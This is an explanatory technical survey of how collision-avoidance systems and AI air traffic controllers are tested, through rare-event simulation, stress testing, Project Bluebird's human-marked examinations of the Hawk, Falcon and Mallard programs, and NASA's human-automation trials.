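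Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that the world's jets have about one mid-air collision every 650 million hours and fly more than 75 million hours a year. At that rate, 600 million hours is about eight years of the world's jet traffic. A simulator that runs 100 aircraft at 1,000 times real speed would need 250 days to cover those hours, and would have to start again after every significant change to the software. The hours also have to be independent. A thousand reruns of one afternoon's traffic, with slightly different winds, provide much less evidence than a thousand different afternoons.

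### Simulating ordinary traffic

A fast-time simulator such as BlueSky advances every aircraft by a small time step, checks for conflicts, lets the control software issue instructions, and repeats. In the Delft experiments on flight levels, BlueSky simulated more than three million flights, or roughly two million flight hours. That was plenty for counting conflicts, but it is only about 0.3% of 600 million flight hours.

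Fast-time simulation is most useful for side effects that are fairly common. *Comparing the Performance of Traffic Coordination Methods for Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Romani de Oliveira, Pinto Neto and colleagues, 2021) simulated drones that shared one altitude. In one case, each of four drones used NASA's detect-and-avoid software, DAIDALUS, to avoid the others on its own. One drone had to keep turning away from the rest and took 672 seconds to arrive. When a central planner allocated the airspace in advance, the slowest drone took 447 seconds.

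The team also tried a rule that favoured passing behind other aircraft. The rule looked better in the four-drone case, where it would have freed the delayed drone much sooner, but over the full set of scenarios it led to many more losses of separation and some near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

### Starting from encounters

Most flight hours pass with no other aircraft nearby. A tester can save a lot of computing by simulating only encounters, the short periods in which two aircraft come close, and calculating the collision rate as a product:

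collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × P(NMAC in an encounter) × P(collision in an NMAC)

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate of less than 0.1 for the last factor. To estimate the middle one, testers need realistic encounters, which they draw from an encounter model. To build the model, they search radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that came close and extract their altitudes, speeds, turns and climb rates. They then fit a probability distribution that preserves the links between these variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. To create a new encounter, a computer draws a starting situation from the distribution and then draws each aircraft's movements step by step.

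The American models behind the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of successors to TCAS, came from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. TCAS follows a long list of rules, whereas ACAS X looks up the current situation in a large table that gives a penalty for each instruction. Designers set a high penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerts and changes of instruction. A computer filled in the table by working backwards from the moment of collision.

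Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, report how a development version of ACAS X for airliners compared with TCAS on three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | NMAC probability with TCAS | NMAC probability with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the radar-based model) | 6.0 million | 2.18×10⁻⁴ | 1.74×10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.36×10⁻⁴ | 3.63×10⁻⁴ | 17% |
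| SA01 | 0.1 million | 4.11×10⁻² | 1.87×10⁻² | 54% |

With millions of encounters, a 20% improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts in a separate set of encounters. But the same TCAS software had a probability of near mid-air collision (NMAC) almost 200 times as high in SA01 as in the radar-based set, so none of these numbers is a risk per flight hour.

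Engineers checked the simulations against tests with real aircraft. Katz and colleagues describe two flight-test campaigns with 279 scripted encounters in total, followed by nine months in which pilots used the system on unscripted flights. These tests exposed problems with alerting and tracking, but 279 encounters are far too few to measure an NMAC probability of about one in 6,000.

#### Comparing two systems

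Showing that one policy is better than another takes much less computing than showing that either is safe enough, especially if both face the same encounters. Suppose policy A has collisions in 60 of 10,000 encounters and policy B in 40. With separate sets of encounters, two equally good policies would show a gap this large about 5% of the time. But if both policies faced the same encounters and 35 of the collisions happened under both, the testers can ignore those 35 and compare the 25 encounters in which only A collided with the 5 in which only B did. Equally good policies would produce a split this uneven about once in 3,000 tests.

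*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) compares two avoidance policies this way. Both faced the same encounters with the same random sensor errors, and the number of collisions without avoidance matched exactly, as it should. One policy was significantly better against three types of intruder, and the two behaved identically against balloons.

#### Making dangerous encounters more common

If the probability of an NMAC is 10⁻⁹ per encounter, even an encounter model requires billions of runs. Importance sampling needs fewer because it simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then corrects for the difference. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves aircraft turning sharply towards each other. A tester could raise this to one in ten in the simulation and count each NMAC in those encounters as one-hundredth of an NMAC.

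The tester has to know which encounters are dangerous. If the tester mistakenly makes a dangerous type rarer in the simulation, the estimate may depend on a handful of NMACs with very large weights, or the simulation may produce none of them. Katz and colleagues describe a partial solution, the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the choice of encounters over several rounds of simulation.

### Multiplying the runs that come close

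Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and devotes more computing to runs that happen to become dangerous. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the idea to 1951. Henk Blom and colleagues applied it to air traffic in 2007.

A tester divides the path to a collision into stages, usually by distance. The computer starts many runs and stops each one when it reaches the first stage or runs out of time. It saves the complete state of every run that reached the stage, including positions, flight plans and equipment failures. It then copies those runs and continues each copy with new random events until it reaches the next stage or runs out of time. The probability of a collision is the product of the fractions of runs that reached each stage.

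Here is an invented example with four stages, each of which 1% of the runs reach:

| Stage | Runs started | Runs that reach it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 miles | 1,000 | 10 | 10⁻² |
| Within 1 mile | 1,000 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Within 1,000 feet | 1,000 | 10 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Collision | 1,000 | 10 | 10⁻⁸ |

The estimate of 10⁻⁸ takes 4,000 runs, whereas direct simulation would need about a billion to produce ten collisions. With only ten successful runs at each stage, the estimate's standard error is about two-thirds of its value, even if the runs are independent. With 10,000 runs per stage, the error falls to about 20%. Copied runs also share a history, so all ten collisions could descend from a single run in the first stage and would then provide much less evidence than ten separate ones.

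Some versions make a fixed number of copies of each successful run instead of keeping the total constant. In the example, 100 copies would keep the total at about 1,000. With 200 copies, the total would double at every stage, and with 50 it would halve until few or no runs were left. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes choosing the number of copies as a balance between computing effort that grows exponentially and an estimate that varies too much.

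The choice of stages matters even more. Ranking runs by distance, a natural measure of danger, gives no priority to two airliners 20 miles apart, even though they may be in great danger if neither can detect the other. If no run in the early stages includes the rare failure that causes most collisions, the final estimate will be too low, and the results will not show the error.

Mathematicians are still improving the method. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) starts with a coarse, fast calculation, adds corrections from finer ones, and samples only the cases where the finer calculation could change whether a case counts as a failure. In air traffic, that might mean using long time steps for most encounters and short ones only where the aircraft pass each other at close to the NMAC distance.

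### Simulating people and equipment that fail

An agent-based risk model gives each person and piece of equipment its own behaviour and ways to fail. *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility* (Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) describes one with 224 parameters, covering drones and air taxis over a 24 by 16 km area south of Paris. In the model, remote pilots control the aircraft and receive warnings and advice from DAIDALUS. The pilots can react slowly or not at all, and operators can plan the wrong altitude. Engines, radio links, altimeters and satellite navigation can fail or become less accurate.

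Advice from DAIDALUS reduced close passes between air taxis (within 50 metres horizontally and 15 metres vertically) from 6.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 flights. The remaining close passes were all over the towns where the aircraft took off and landed. DAIDALUS was not designed for vertical take-off and landing, so the model switched it off during those phases. In another test, with drones crossing the area, pilots prevented the most close passes when they reacted in an average of three seconds rather than nine and followed advice on both altitude and direction.

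Stroeve and colleagues used splitting to extend their simulation from close passes to collisions. They ran 5,000 copies of a 12-hour period through four stages, the first at 100 metres horizontally and 30 vertically and the last a collision. The probability per flight fell from 10⁻² at the first stage to 10⁻⁴ for a collision. A rate that high did not really require splitting, since a plain simulation of the same size, with 360,000 flights, would have produced a few dozen collisions. The study was a demonstration of the method, without strategic deconfliction or tactical control, and the collision rate was tens of thousands of times the airliner target.

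#### Failures that affect everyone

Some failures affect a single aircraft, and others affect every aircraft in the region. A regional failure may be so rare that it never occurs in the simulation, even though it accounts for much of the risk. Stroeve and colleagues therefore simulate working and failed conditions separately and combine the results:

total risk = sum of (probability of each condition × risk under that condition)

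For example, suppose that satellite navigation over a city is out for one hour in 100,000, and that the collision risk during an outage is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Outages then add 10⁻⁸ per flight hour to the average risk, which is twice the limit of 5×10⁻⁹, even if there is no collision risk the rest of the time.

In *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, Thipphavong simulated NASA's design for automated control of airliners, which has a main system, a backup, TCAS and the pilots' own lookout. Each of ten billion trials began with two aircraft heading for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and each component might fail. The NMAC still happened in 262 trials, and a shared failure accounted for most of the risk. A faster version used nine small simulations, each starting from the failures that an earlier one had produced. It took 4% of the time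 and gave an estimate about 11% higher.

In about 93% of the estimated NMACs, the system on the ground could not locate at least one of the aircraft. A broken transponder can hide an aircraft from the main system, the backup and TCAS all at once. Cases in which both ground systems detected a conflict and both failed to resolve it contributed only about one-millionth of the total, so a better algorithm for choosing manoeuvres would have made almost no difference.

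The faster version gives nearly the same answer as the slower one, but that answer may still be wrong. About a third of the NMACs in the model were collisions, whereas Katz and colleagues cite an estimate of less than a tenth. Different definitions of an NMAC may explain part of the gap. Still, this input could change the collision risk more than threefold, so the 11% difference between methods matters little by comparison.

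### Replaying real mistakes

Another approach is to test whether software would have prevented past incidents in which controllers made a mistake. Paielli's *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace* tested the backup system from the same NASA design on recordings of 100 losses of separation that officials had attributed to controllers. The program received the recorded radar data as if it were live. When it predicted a loss of separation within two minutes, it could change an aircraft's altitude. A simulator then replaced the recorded altitude with the new one, after a ten-second delay for the pilot to react.

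In one incident, two airliners were approaching almost head-on at FL 350 and FL 360 when the controller cleared the higher one to descend to FL 280. They lost separation 39 seconds later and came within 2 miles and 300 feet of each other. When the controller entered the new altitude, the program immediately detected the conflict and rejected the entry. An earlier study found that clearances to a new altitude led directly to about 43% of the recorded errors.

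The program resolved 84 of the 100 cases. Paielli then added altitude entries that the controllers had failed to make and corrected others to match what the pilots had understood, which raised the number of resolved cases to 94. The lower figure better indicates how the program would have performed with the data it would actually have received.

Replay tests software against mistakes people really made, including some a designer might not think of. But every case began with a human error, so the test can't show what new errors the software would introduce. It also can't provide a collision rate. As a chapter in the book edited by Pérez Castán and Rodríguez Sanz points out, incidents are too rare for reliable statistics, and people don't report all of them. The rest of the recording stays fixed, so an aircraft may still make a turn the controller ordered to resolve a conflict, even though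 the software has already removed that conflict.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most probable way a system can fail. The search program controls the random events in a simulator, such as when a pilot turns or starts to climb. It receives a large reward if the run ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and a penalty proportional to the miss distance if it doesn't. It also receives a penalty for each improbable event. A failure that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore scores higher than a failure that needs two events that each have a probability of 1 in 100.

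Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of them. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had told a pilot to climb or descend but before the pilot reacted, so following the instruction moved the aircraft towards each other.

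Searches with three aircraft found a near mid-air collision in 25 of 100 encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some runs each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

The 18% is not a collision risk, because the program chose the random events to cause trouble and the encounters were already likely to lead to an NMAC. The program also ran TCAS and ACAS X side by side. In 2,700 searches for runs in which only ACAS X had an NMAC, it found 28, and in 2,700 searches for runs in which only TCAS did, it found 39. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that this result agreed with the ordinary simulations, but the ratio of 28 to 39 does not measure how much safer ACAS X is. If a search finds nothing, the program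 may have missed a failure, or there may be none to find.

#### Proofs

Some mathematical methods can rule out a failure completely. For example, a program can check every input to a small neural network and prove that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the other aircraft is below. Lee and colleagues note that such exhaustive methods scale poorly to large systems, so engineers often apply them to simplified models or to parts of a system. The bound on losses of separation in *Plan-and-Avoid* also comes from a proof and needs no simulated hours, though it depends on measured navigation errors.

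### Which methods estimate a rate?

A safety case needs examples of failures, so that engineers know what to fix, and an estimate of how often failures happen, so that regulators can compare the system with a target. A method that is good at finding failures may be useless for estimating their rate.

| Method | Can it find failures? | Can it estimate a collision rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-time simulation | Common ones | Only if collisions are fairly frequent |
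| Encounter model with random runs | Moderately rare ones | Yes, if the encounter rate is known |
| Importance splitting | Those that its stages lead to | Yes, including very low rates |
| Agent-based risk model | Combinations of human and equipment failures | Yes, usually with splitting or a similar method |
| Replay of recorded errors | Weaknesses against known mistakes | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | Very rare ones | No |
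| Formal proof | Yes, or it can rule them out | It can give an upper limit |

The two kinds of method work well together. If most failures in stress testing begin with a late reversal of an instruction, a tester can add a stage for such reversals to a splitting calculation.

### What more runs cannot fix

#### Wrong assumptions about behaviour

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, simulated pilots obeyed every instruction from ACAS X, responding exactly five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. Real pilots are less predictable. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the crew of one followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

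Even occasional failures to follow TCAS instructions matter. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS divides the collision risk by about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. If one crew fails to respond in 5% of encounters, and the risk in those encounters is the same as if only one aircraft had TCAS, the remaining risk rises by about a third. It would probably rise further if the crew manoeuvred against the instruction, as one did at Überlingen.

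Assumptions can also make a system look worse than it is. The simulator that Lee and colleagues used did not model the early warnings pilots get about nearby traffic, so the simulated pilots probably made sudden manoeuvres towards other aircraft more often than real pilots would.

#### Dependent failures

Suppose a main system and its backup each fail once in 10,000 conflicts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million conflicts. But if 1% of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both fail about once in a million, or 100 times as often. A simulation that treats the failures as independent will give the lower rate no matter how many times it runs.

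Thipphavong's model included the shared transponder but otherwise assumed that component failures were independent. It also assumed that pilots would correctly carry out any resolution they received, that the resolution would work in all traffic, and that the same two aircraft would not come into conflict again. The last two assumptions are doubtful in crowded airspace, where one manoeuvre can cause the next conflict.

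#### Traffic that changes

Encounter models describe traffic as it was during the recording period. For aircraft under air traffic control, they also reflect controllers' instructions, which make the movements of the two aircraft in an encounter depend on each other. If software replaces the controllers, the collision-avoidance system will have to handle different encounters, and the old model may no longer fit. New aircraft such as air taxis have few or no recorded encounters, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

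The designers of TCAS based it on the aircraft and traffic densities of the 1990s. As traffic grew denser, especially near airports, it produced many unnecessary alerts, which can make pilots trust it less. A digital twin such as BluebirdDT, a simulator fitted to data from a real airspace, can reproduce present traffic more accurately, but it has no data on how airlines and pilots will behave once a new system is in use.

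#### Learned policies tested on familiar traffic

Researchers usually test a learned policy on new encounters from the same simulator that trained it. Such a test can show whether the policy has merely memorised its training runs, but not how it would handle situations that the simulator never produces. The policy may even have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Repeated tuning can cause a milder version of this problem. Engineers spent 15 months alternating between testing ACAS X and changing it, and any encounters they reused in that process would give too favourable a result in a final test.

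*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) takes a learned policy that gives speed instructions in a structured low-altitude sector and extends it to unstructured airspace. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) adds a safety filter to a learned policy for small drones and examines what happens when satellite navigation becomes less accurate. This case is demanding because each drone relies on positions that the others broadcast, and a regional problem can make many of those positions wrong at once.

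Estimates of very rare collisions under learned separation policies are still hard to find. For example, the results for learned air taxi policies in Texas are averages over 20 traffic scenarios, which are enough to show that losses of separation were common but far too few to support a rate near 5×10⁻⁹. Splitting and adaptive stress testing are better suited to rare collisions. Both need only a simulator and can treat the policy as a black box, and researchers have already used both on self-driving software.

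#### Checking the model in service

Once a system is in use, real flights can test part of the calculation. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an instruction to climb or descend, and organisations collect these messages to look for problems. A fleet of 1,000 air taxis that each flew 2,000 hours a year would need 300 years to complete 600 million hours. But if the four-stage example gave probabilities per flight hour, the fleet should have about 200 events a year at the second stage and two at the third. If second-stage events were happening at a rate of 2,000 a year, the operator would know within weeks that the model was wrong. The estimated probability of the last step, from a very close pass to a collision, would still depend almost entirely on the simulation.

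## How are AI controllers examined against human standards?

Besides keeping the collision rate low, a controller must deliver aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level and make plans that still work if a pilot responds slowly or an aircraft climbs poorly. Trainee controllers demonstrate these skills by controlling simulated traffic while an instructor watches. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tested computer programs with an adapted version of this examination, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). The simulated traffic consists entirely of airliners.

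### The simulator

The project's simulator, BluebirdDT, is a digital twin of the airspace that London's area control centre handles. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes its data, which cover more than 20 million flights since 2016. Radar gives each aircraft's position about every six seconds. Other systems supply flight plans, controllers' instructions, agreements between sectors and wind data. A program or a person can take over one sector while the twin replays the recorded traffic around it. Aircraft in that sector follow the new controller's instructions, so the twin has to predict their paths.

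Climbs and descents are the hardest to predict. Controllers don't know an aircraft's weight or its airline's preferred speeds, and two Boeing 737s with the same instruction can take quite different times to reach the same level. EUROCONTROL's standard performance model, BADA, gives a single profile for each aircraft type. BluebirdDT instead gives each aircraft its own drag in a descent:

drag at height h = average(h) + a₁ × shape₁(h) + a₂ × shape₂(h) + …

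The average and the shapes come from recorded flights, and each shape is a typical way flights differ from the average. The twin draws the weights a₁, a₂ and so on at random for each aircraft. It varies airspeed in the same way, and in climbs it varies thrust instead of drag. BADA's energy equations then turn these values into a flight path, which keeps the result physically plausible. For cruising aircraft, the twin draws speeds from the records.

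In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) use an assurance case to argue that the twin is accurate enough to train and test AI controllers. They split this broad claim into smaller ones that data can support or refute, but do not yet claim to have proved the broad one.

Pepper and colleagues compared how long simulated and real Boeing 737-800s took to finish their descents. At any given time, the shares of simulated and real aircraft that had finished differed by at most 16 percentage points. When the twin made a single best forecast, its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. That is a large improvement, but over two minutes an error of that size would still add up to more than the 1,000-foot separation minimum. The comparison may also overstate the twin's accuracy, because it used the week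 of 1 July 2019, which falls within the July to September 2019 period that Keane and colleagues give for the training data.

The twin also has to reproduce the 31 practice exercises that trainees work through at the NATS college, which has its own simulator. Researchers took recordings of about 32 trainee runs for each exercise and issued the same instructions at the same moments in BluebirdDT. They then compared the aircraft's positions every six seconds. Instructors had advised that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both limits.

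Averages can hide a single aircraft that strays much farther than the rest, which can be enough to create or remove a conflict. In one of the three exam exercises, about 8% of aircraft exceeded a limit, and the researchers checked such cases by hand.

The college's simulator does not include random variation in aircraft performance, and BluebirdDT also leaves it out for these exercises. The examination therefore did not test the programs on the uncertain climbs and speeds that BluebirdDT can produce for real sectors.

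### The examination

The college's Basic course lasts five months. Trainees control traffic in a fictional sector called Medway and speak by radio to someone playing the pilots. Instructors mark them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with other sectors, communication and human factors, which include resilience after a mistake.

The programs face only the first four. They send instructions as data, so nobody tests their radio phraseology. The levels at which aircraft must leave the sector are fixed in advance. The adapted version also leaves out the rule that eastbound and westbound flights use different levels.

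The examination consists of three 30-minute runs that the candidate has not seen before. An instructor watches each run, marks each competency on a four-point scale and writes a report to justify the marks. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and grades each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor usually forgives a small isolated error but not a repeated one.

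A satisfactory rating for safety requires more than keeping the separation minimum. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if they could give no further instructions. Suppose an aircraft at FL 330 wants to climb to FL 380 and will come within 5 miles of another at FL 360 in three minutes. If it climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it will be 1,500 feet above the other aircraft by then, so a controller could clear it straight to FL 380 and they would stay separated. But at 1,200 feet a minute it would be only 600 feet above, which is a loss of separation. A careful controller clears it to FL 350 and allows the rest of the climb once the two have passed.

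Two programs, Hawk and Falcon, were given the examination in January 2025, and an improved Hawk was given it again in August. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon plans waypoints and flight levels for each aircraft, then repeatedly varies the plans and keeps the changes that work best. The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory.

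| Attempt | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three attempts failed on safety, although the assessor commented that aircraft stayed separated under both programs. Falcon repeatedly left aircraft in situations where safety was not ensured. Hawk gave one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times.

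In Hawk's January attempt, three aircraft also failed to reach their agreed exit levels, and one missed by so much that it affected two sectors above. In real airspace, aircraft that cross a boundary at an unexpected level account for much of the risk under RVSM. Hawk's plans also tended to be short-term. The developers then changed its rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft left the sector at the agreed level.

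Some of that improvement may be specific to the test. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examination exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same traffic twice. Its developers had also read the reports on its first attempt.

Computing speed was another cause of failure. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, Richard Cannon of NATS says that one program had to plan less far ahead to run in real time. It then struggled with long-term planning.

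Pepper and colleagues describe the August result as close to a pass. But safety is the most important competency, and a human trainee who passes this course must still complete several stages of training before getting a licence.

### Why people do the marking

A simulator could run thousands of scenarios and count losses of separation without any instructors. Carvell and colleagues argue that such counts miss much of what makes control good, because controllers' judgements are hard to turn into numbers. Their results support this, since both programs would have received a perfect safety score based on losses of separation. The developers also learned what to fix from the written reports.

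Instructors do not have to mark every test. Once they have explained what "ensured" separation means, a program can check for it by simulating what happens if no one gives another instruction. BluebirdDT already calculates some indicators of this kind, and the project plans to develop more from the instructors' comments. People may therefore be most useful for deciding what to measure and checking that the measurements agree with their judgement.

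Human marking is slow because the three runs take 90 minutes in real time. The twin could simulate about 75 hours of traffic in one sector in that time. The examination also provides almost no evidence about rare events, because 90 minutes without a loss of separation is compatible with a true rate of up to two an hour.

The examination is also hard for outsiders to repeat. The exercises are confidential, although the project plans to release an open sector with similar ones. Because there is no fixed pass mark, another assessor might also reach a different verdict.

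Carvell and colleagues tested how well instructors agree by asking at least seven of them to mark each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by programs. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Kendall's W, which follows almost directly from that average and so adds little evidence, was 0.64. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, though "moderate" would be fairer for one instructor marking alone. By a standard formula, the average of seven instructors' marks would have a reliability of about 0.9, but an examination run has one instructor and relies on the assessor to even out differences.

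Instructors graded programs about as consistently as they graded trainees. They could still share a bias, because people who teach the same techniques may all mark down an unusual but safe solution. Hawk, whose rules came from human experts, scored higher than Falcon on controlling, and Carvell and colleagues attribute this partly to Hawk's more recognisable methods. One practical reason to reward familiar methods is that a person who has to take over can understand them more quickly. This reason is weaker if the program will never hand over to a person.

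The twin is now also used to select people. NATS (2026) reports that it used a platform derived from the project to assess trainees in autumn 2025. Aerospace America describes a plan for a 2026 experiment that would test the AI programs on real-time traffic data rather than on traffic designed by instructors.

### How Agent Mallard chooses a clearance

Another of the project's programs, Agent Mallard, checks that separation is ensured before it gives an instruction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has a centre line and a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. The outer lanes are 7 miles apart, and each aircraft may stray up to a mile from its lane, which leaves at least the required 5 miles between them. Two aircraft meeting head-on can each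 move into the lane on their left. If only one moved, they would pass too close.

Lanes greatly reduce the number of choices. With headings in steps of 5 degrees and 20 flight levels, one aircraft has 1,440 combinations of heading and level, and a pair has more than two million. With three lanes and 20 levels, one aircraft has 60 combinations and a pair has 3,600. Mallard narrows the search further by trying a short list of standard solutions:

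1. It gives every aircraft an efficient plan that ignores other traffic. The aircraft climbs to its preferred level, follows its route and descends as late as it can.
2. It simulates the whole sector up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind and in how quickly pilots respond.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by whether the aircraft are climbing, level or descending, the angle between their tracks and their relative speeds.
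4. It tries the solutions for that type of conflict in a fixed order. The general list starts with a change of lane, then a descent for one aircraft, then a climb.
5. It simulates the whole sector again after each change. If a new conflict appears, it tries to solve that too. If it can't, it undoes the change and tries the next solution.
6. It accepts the first plan that is safe for everyone, even if another would use less fuel.

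For example, suppose Mallard first tries sending one of the two airliners that cross at FL 350 down to FL 330, and the simulation shows it meeting a third aircraft there 12 minutes later. If no solution works for that new conflict, Mallard cancels the descent and tries a climb to FL 370.

Each plan must also pass a check for lost communication. Mallard simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft in the sector receives another instruction and each continues with its last one. A plan that starts a climb now and relies on a later instruction to stop it below other traffic fails this check. The climb to FL 380 in the earlier example might pass in an average simulation but fail in one with a slow climb. The check is therefore close to the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed to meet, but it depends on how well the simulator predicts slow climbs.

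Mallard also ties instructions to positions instead of times. For instance, it might let an aircraft resume its climb once another has passed, so the plan still works if the wind delays one of them.

#### Limits of the search

Mallard can make at most three changes in one search. In the published version, this limit applies across all conflicts, so Mallard would fail on four unrelated conflicts even if each were easy to solve. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and say it could be raised, but that would take more computing.

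Computing time could already be a problem. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so simulating an hour of traffic would take 72 seconds. With six solutions per conflict and up to three changes, the longest search would need 258 simulations after the first one, which would take more than five hours if each covered an hour of traffic. Mallard is supposed to repeat its cycle every few seconds. Faster trajectory prediction, using several processors and finding a solution early would all shorten the search, but Kent and colleagues have not yet published Mallard's computing times.

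If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied flight levels and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests.

#### What has been tested

Controllers and instructors reviewed Mallard's types of conflict and its lists of solutions, and found that its reasoning broadly matched their own. The researchers have also built Mallard's main parts and run them on a few basic exercises with isolated conflicts. In these early tests, it resolved the conflicts without creating new ones. Mallard has not yet taken the full examination, and the researchers have not tested its displays with controllers.

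### Learned controllers and language models

Hawk, Falcon and Mallard use rules or search. Many recent controllers, including some of the five programs researchers have developed with BluebirdDT, learn by trial and error instead. The 2025 examinations did not include a learned program, so the results can't show whether learning does better or worse than rules.

Kent and colleagues give several reasons for caution about learned controllers. The controllers' choices are hard to explain, and researchers often simplify the airspace to make training succeed. Some controllers also issue a stream of tiny heading or speed corrections, which pilots could not follow by radio. One remedy combines these corrections into a single instruction.

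The learned air taxi policies still allowed losses of separation in ordinary simulated traffic over Texas. Hawk and Falcon had none in their examinations, but the comparison is weak because they controlled airliners in short exercises designed for beginners, while the Texas tests involved dense air taxi traffic.

In Project Bluebird, language models write traffic scenarios for testing other programs. In one set of tests, GPT-5 had to place up to 30 aircraft on a simplified map so that none came into conflict. After feedback on its mistakes, it met every benchmark. This task is a crude form of strategic deconfliction, but it did not test control under uncertainty or time pressure, because the map's points were 20 nautical miles apart and the aircraft moved in fixed steps. Any program that can send instructions to the simulator can take the NATS examination, so a language model could take it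 on the same terms as Hawk.

### NASA's trials with human controllers

Fifteen years before Hawk's first attempt, NASA tested how people and automation would manage a crowded sector together. *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, by Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, describes the 2010 simulation, which used Erzberger's design for automated control of airliners. Controllers handled the conflicts that the automation could not solve, routed aircraft around storms and kept arrivals on schedule.

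Twelve controllers, six of them recently retired, took turns running eight high-altitude sectors over the central United States, with one controller per sector at a time. The four runs lasted three hours each and involved either 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft.

These sectors handled far more traffic than normal, averaging about 24 aircraft at once and peaking at 62, compared with a usual limit of 18. Aircraft flew on average less than a mile farther than planned, and those on a schedule were about six to eight seconds late.

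The safety results were much less impressive. Without intervention, the traffic would have produced 1,450 losses of separation. Controllers and automation together prevented 97% of them, but 42 still occurred, about one every 55 flight hours. The count left out losses shorter than 12 seconds and those with at least 800 feet of vertical spacing.

In 64% of the 42 cases, the automation detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all. Controllers' errors contributed to 12%, and in another 12% a controller and the automation both tried to solve the same conflict. (A case could have more than one cause.) At least one aircraft was climbing or descending in 33 of the 42. In about a quarter, the automation had turned an aircraft off its route to avoid one conflict, which led to another.

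Workload depended more on storms and arrival schedules than on the number of aircraft in a sector. On a scale from 1 to 7, controllers rated their mental workload at 4.75 with storms and 3.67 without. They rated it at 4.62 when arrivals often needed long delays to fit the schedule and 3.41 when they needed little delay. Some described the quiet periods as "dull and boring". In about a quarter of the ratings given after the third hour, controllers called the operation uncontrollable. That hour had 20 of the 42 losses of separation. The researchers also noticed that 31% of the losses came in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's shift. Those minutes made up about 22% of each one-hour shift, so with only 42 events the excess could be due to chance.

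Controllers who wanted a task back from the automation most often chose approving climbs and descents. Controllers most wanted to hand over the work of returning aircraft to their routes after an emergency turn, and NASA then began to automate that work.

A companion study, *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen* by Wing, Prevot and colleagues, compared this design with one in which pilots used onboard software to keep their distance from other aircraft. It found no substantial difference in performance where the two could be compared. In both designs, software detected some conflicts too late.

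These results did not lead quickly to an operational system. In 2014, an official review found that the FAA had still not decided how much to automate or how to divide the work between the ground and the cockpit. In 2016, Lewis, Aweiss and colleagues wrote in *A Review of Function Allocation and En Route Separation Assurance* that progress towards use had stalled.

### When a person has to take over

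Controllers in the NASA trial often took over a single conflict that the automation could not solve, but they never had to take over a whole sector because the automation kept running. The trial therefore shows that a person can supervise 62 aircraft with working automation, but it did not test whether that person could cope if the automation stopped.

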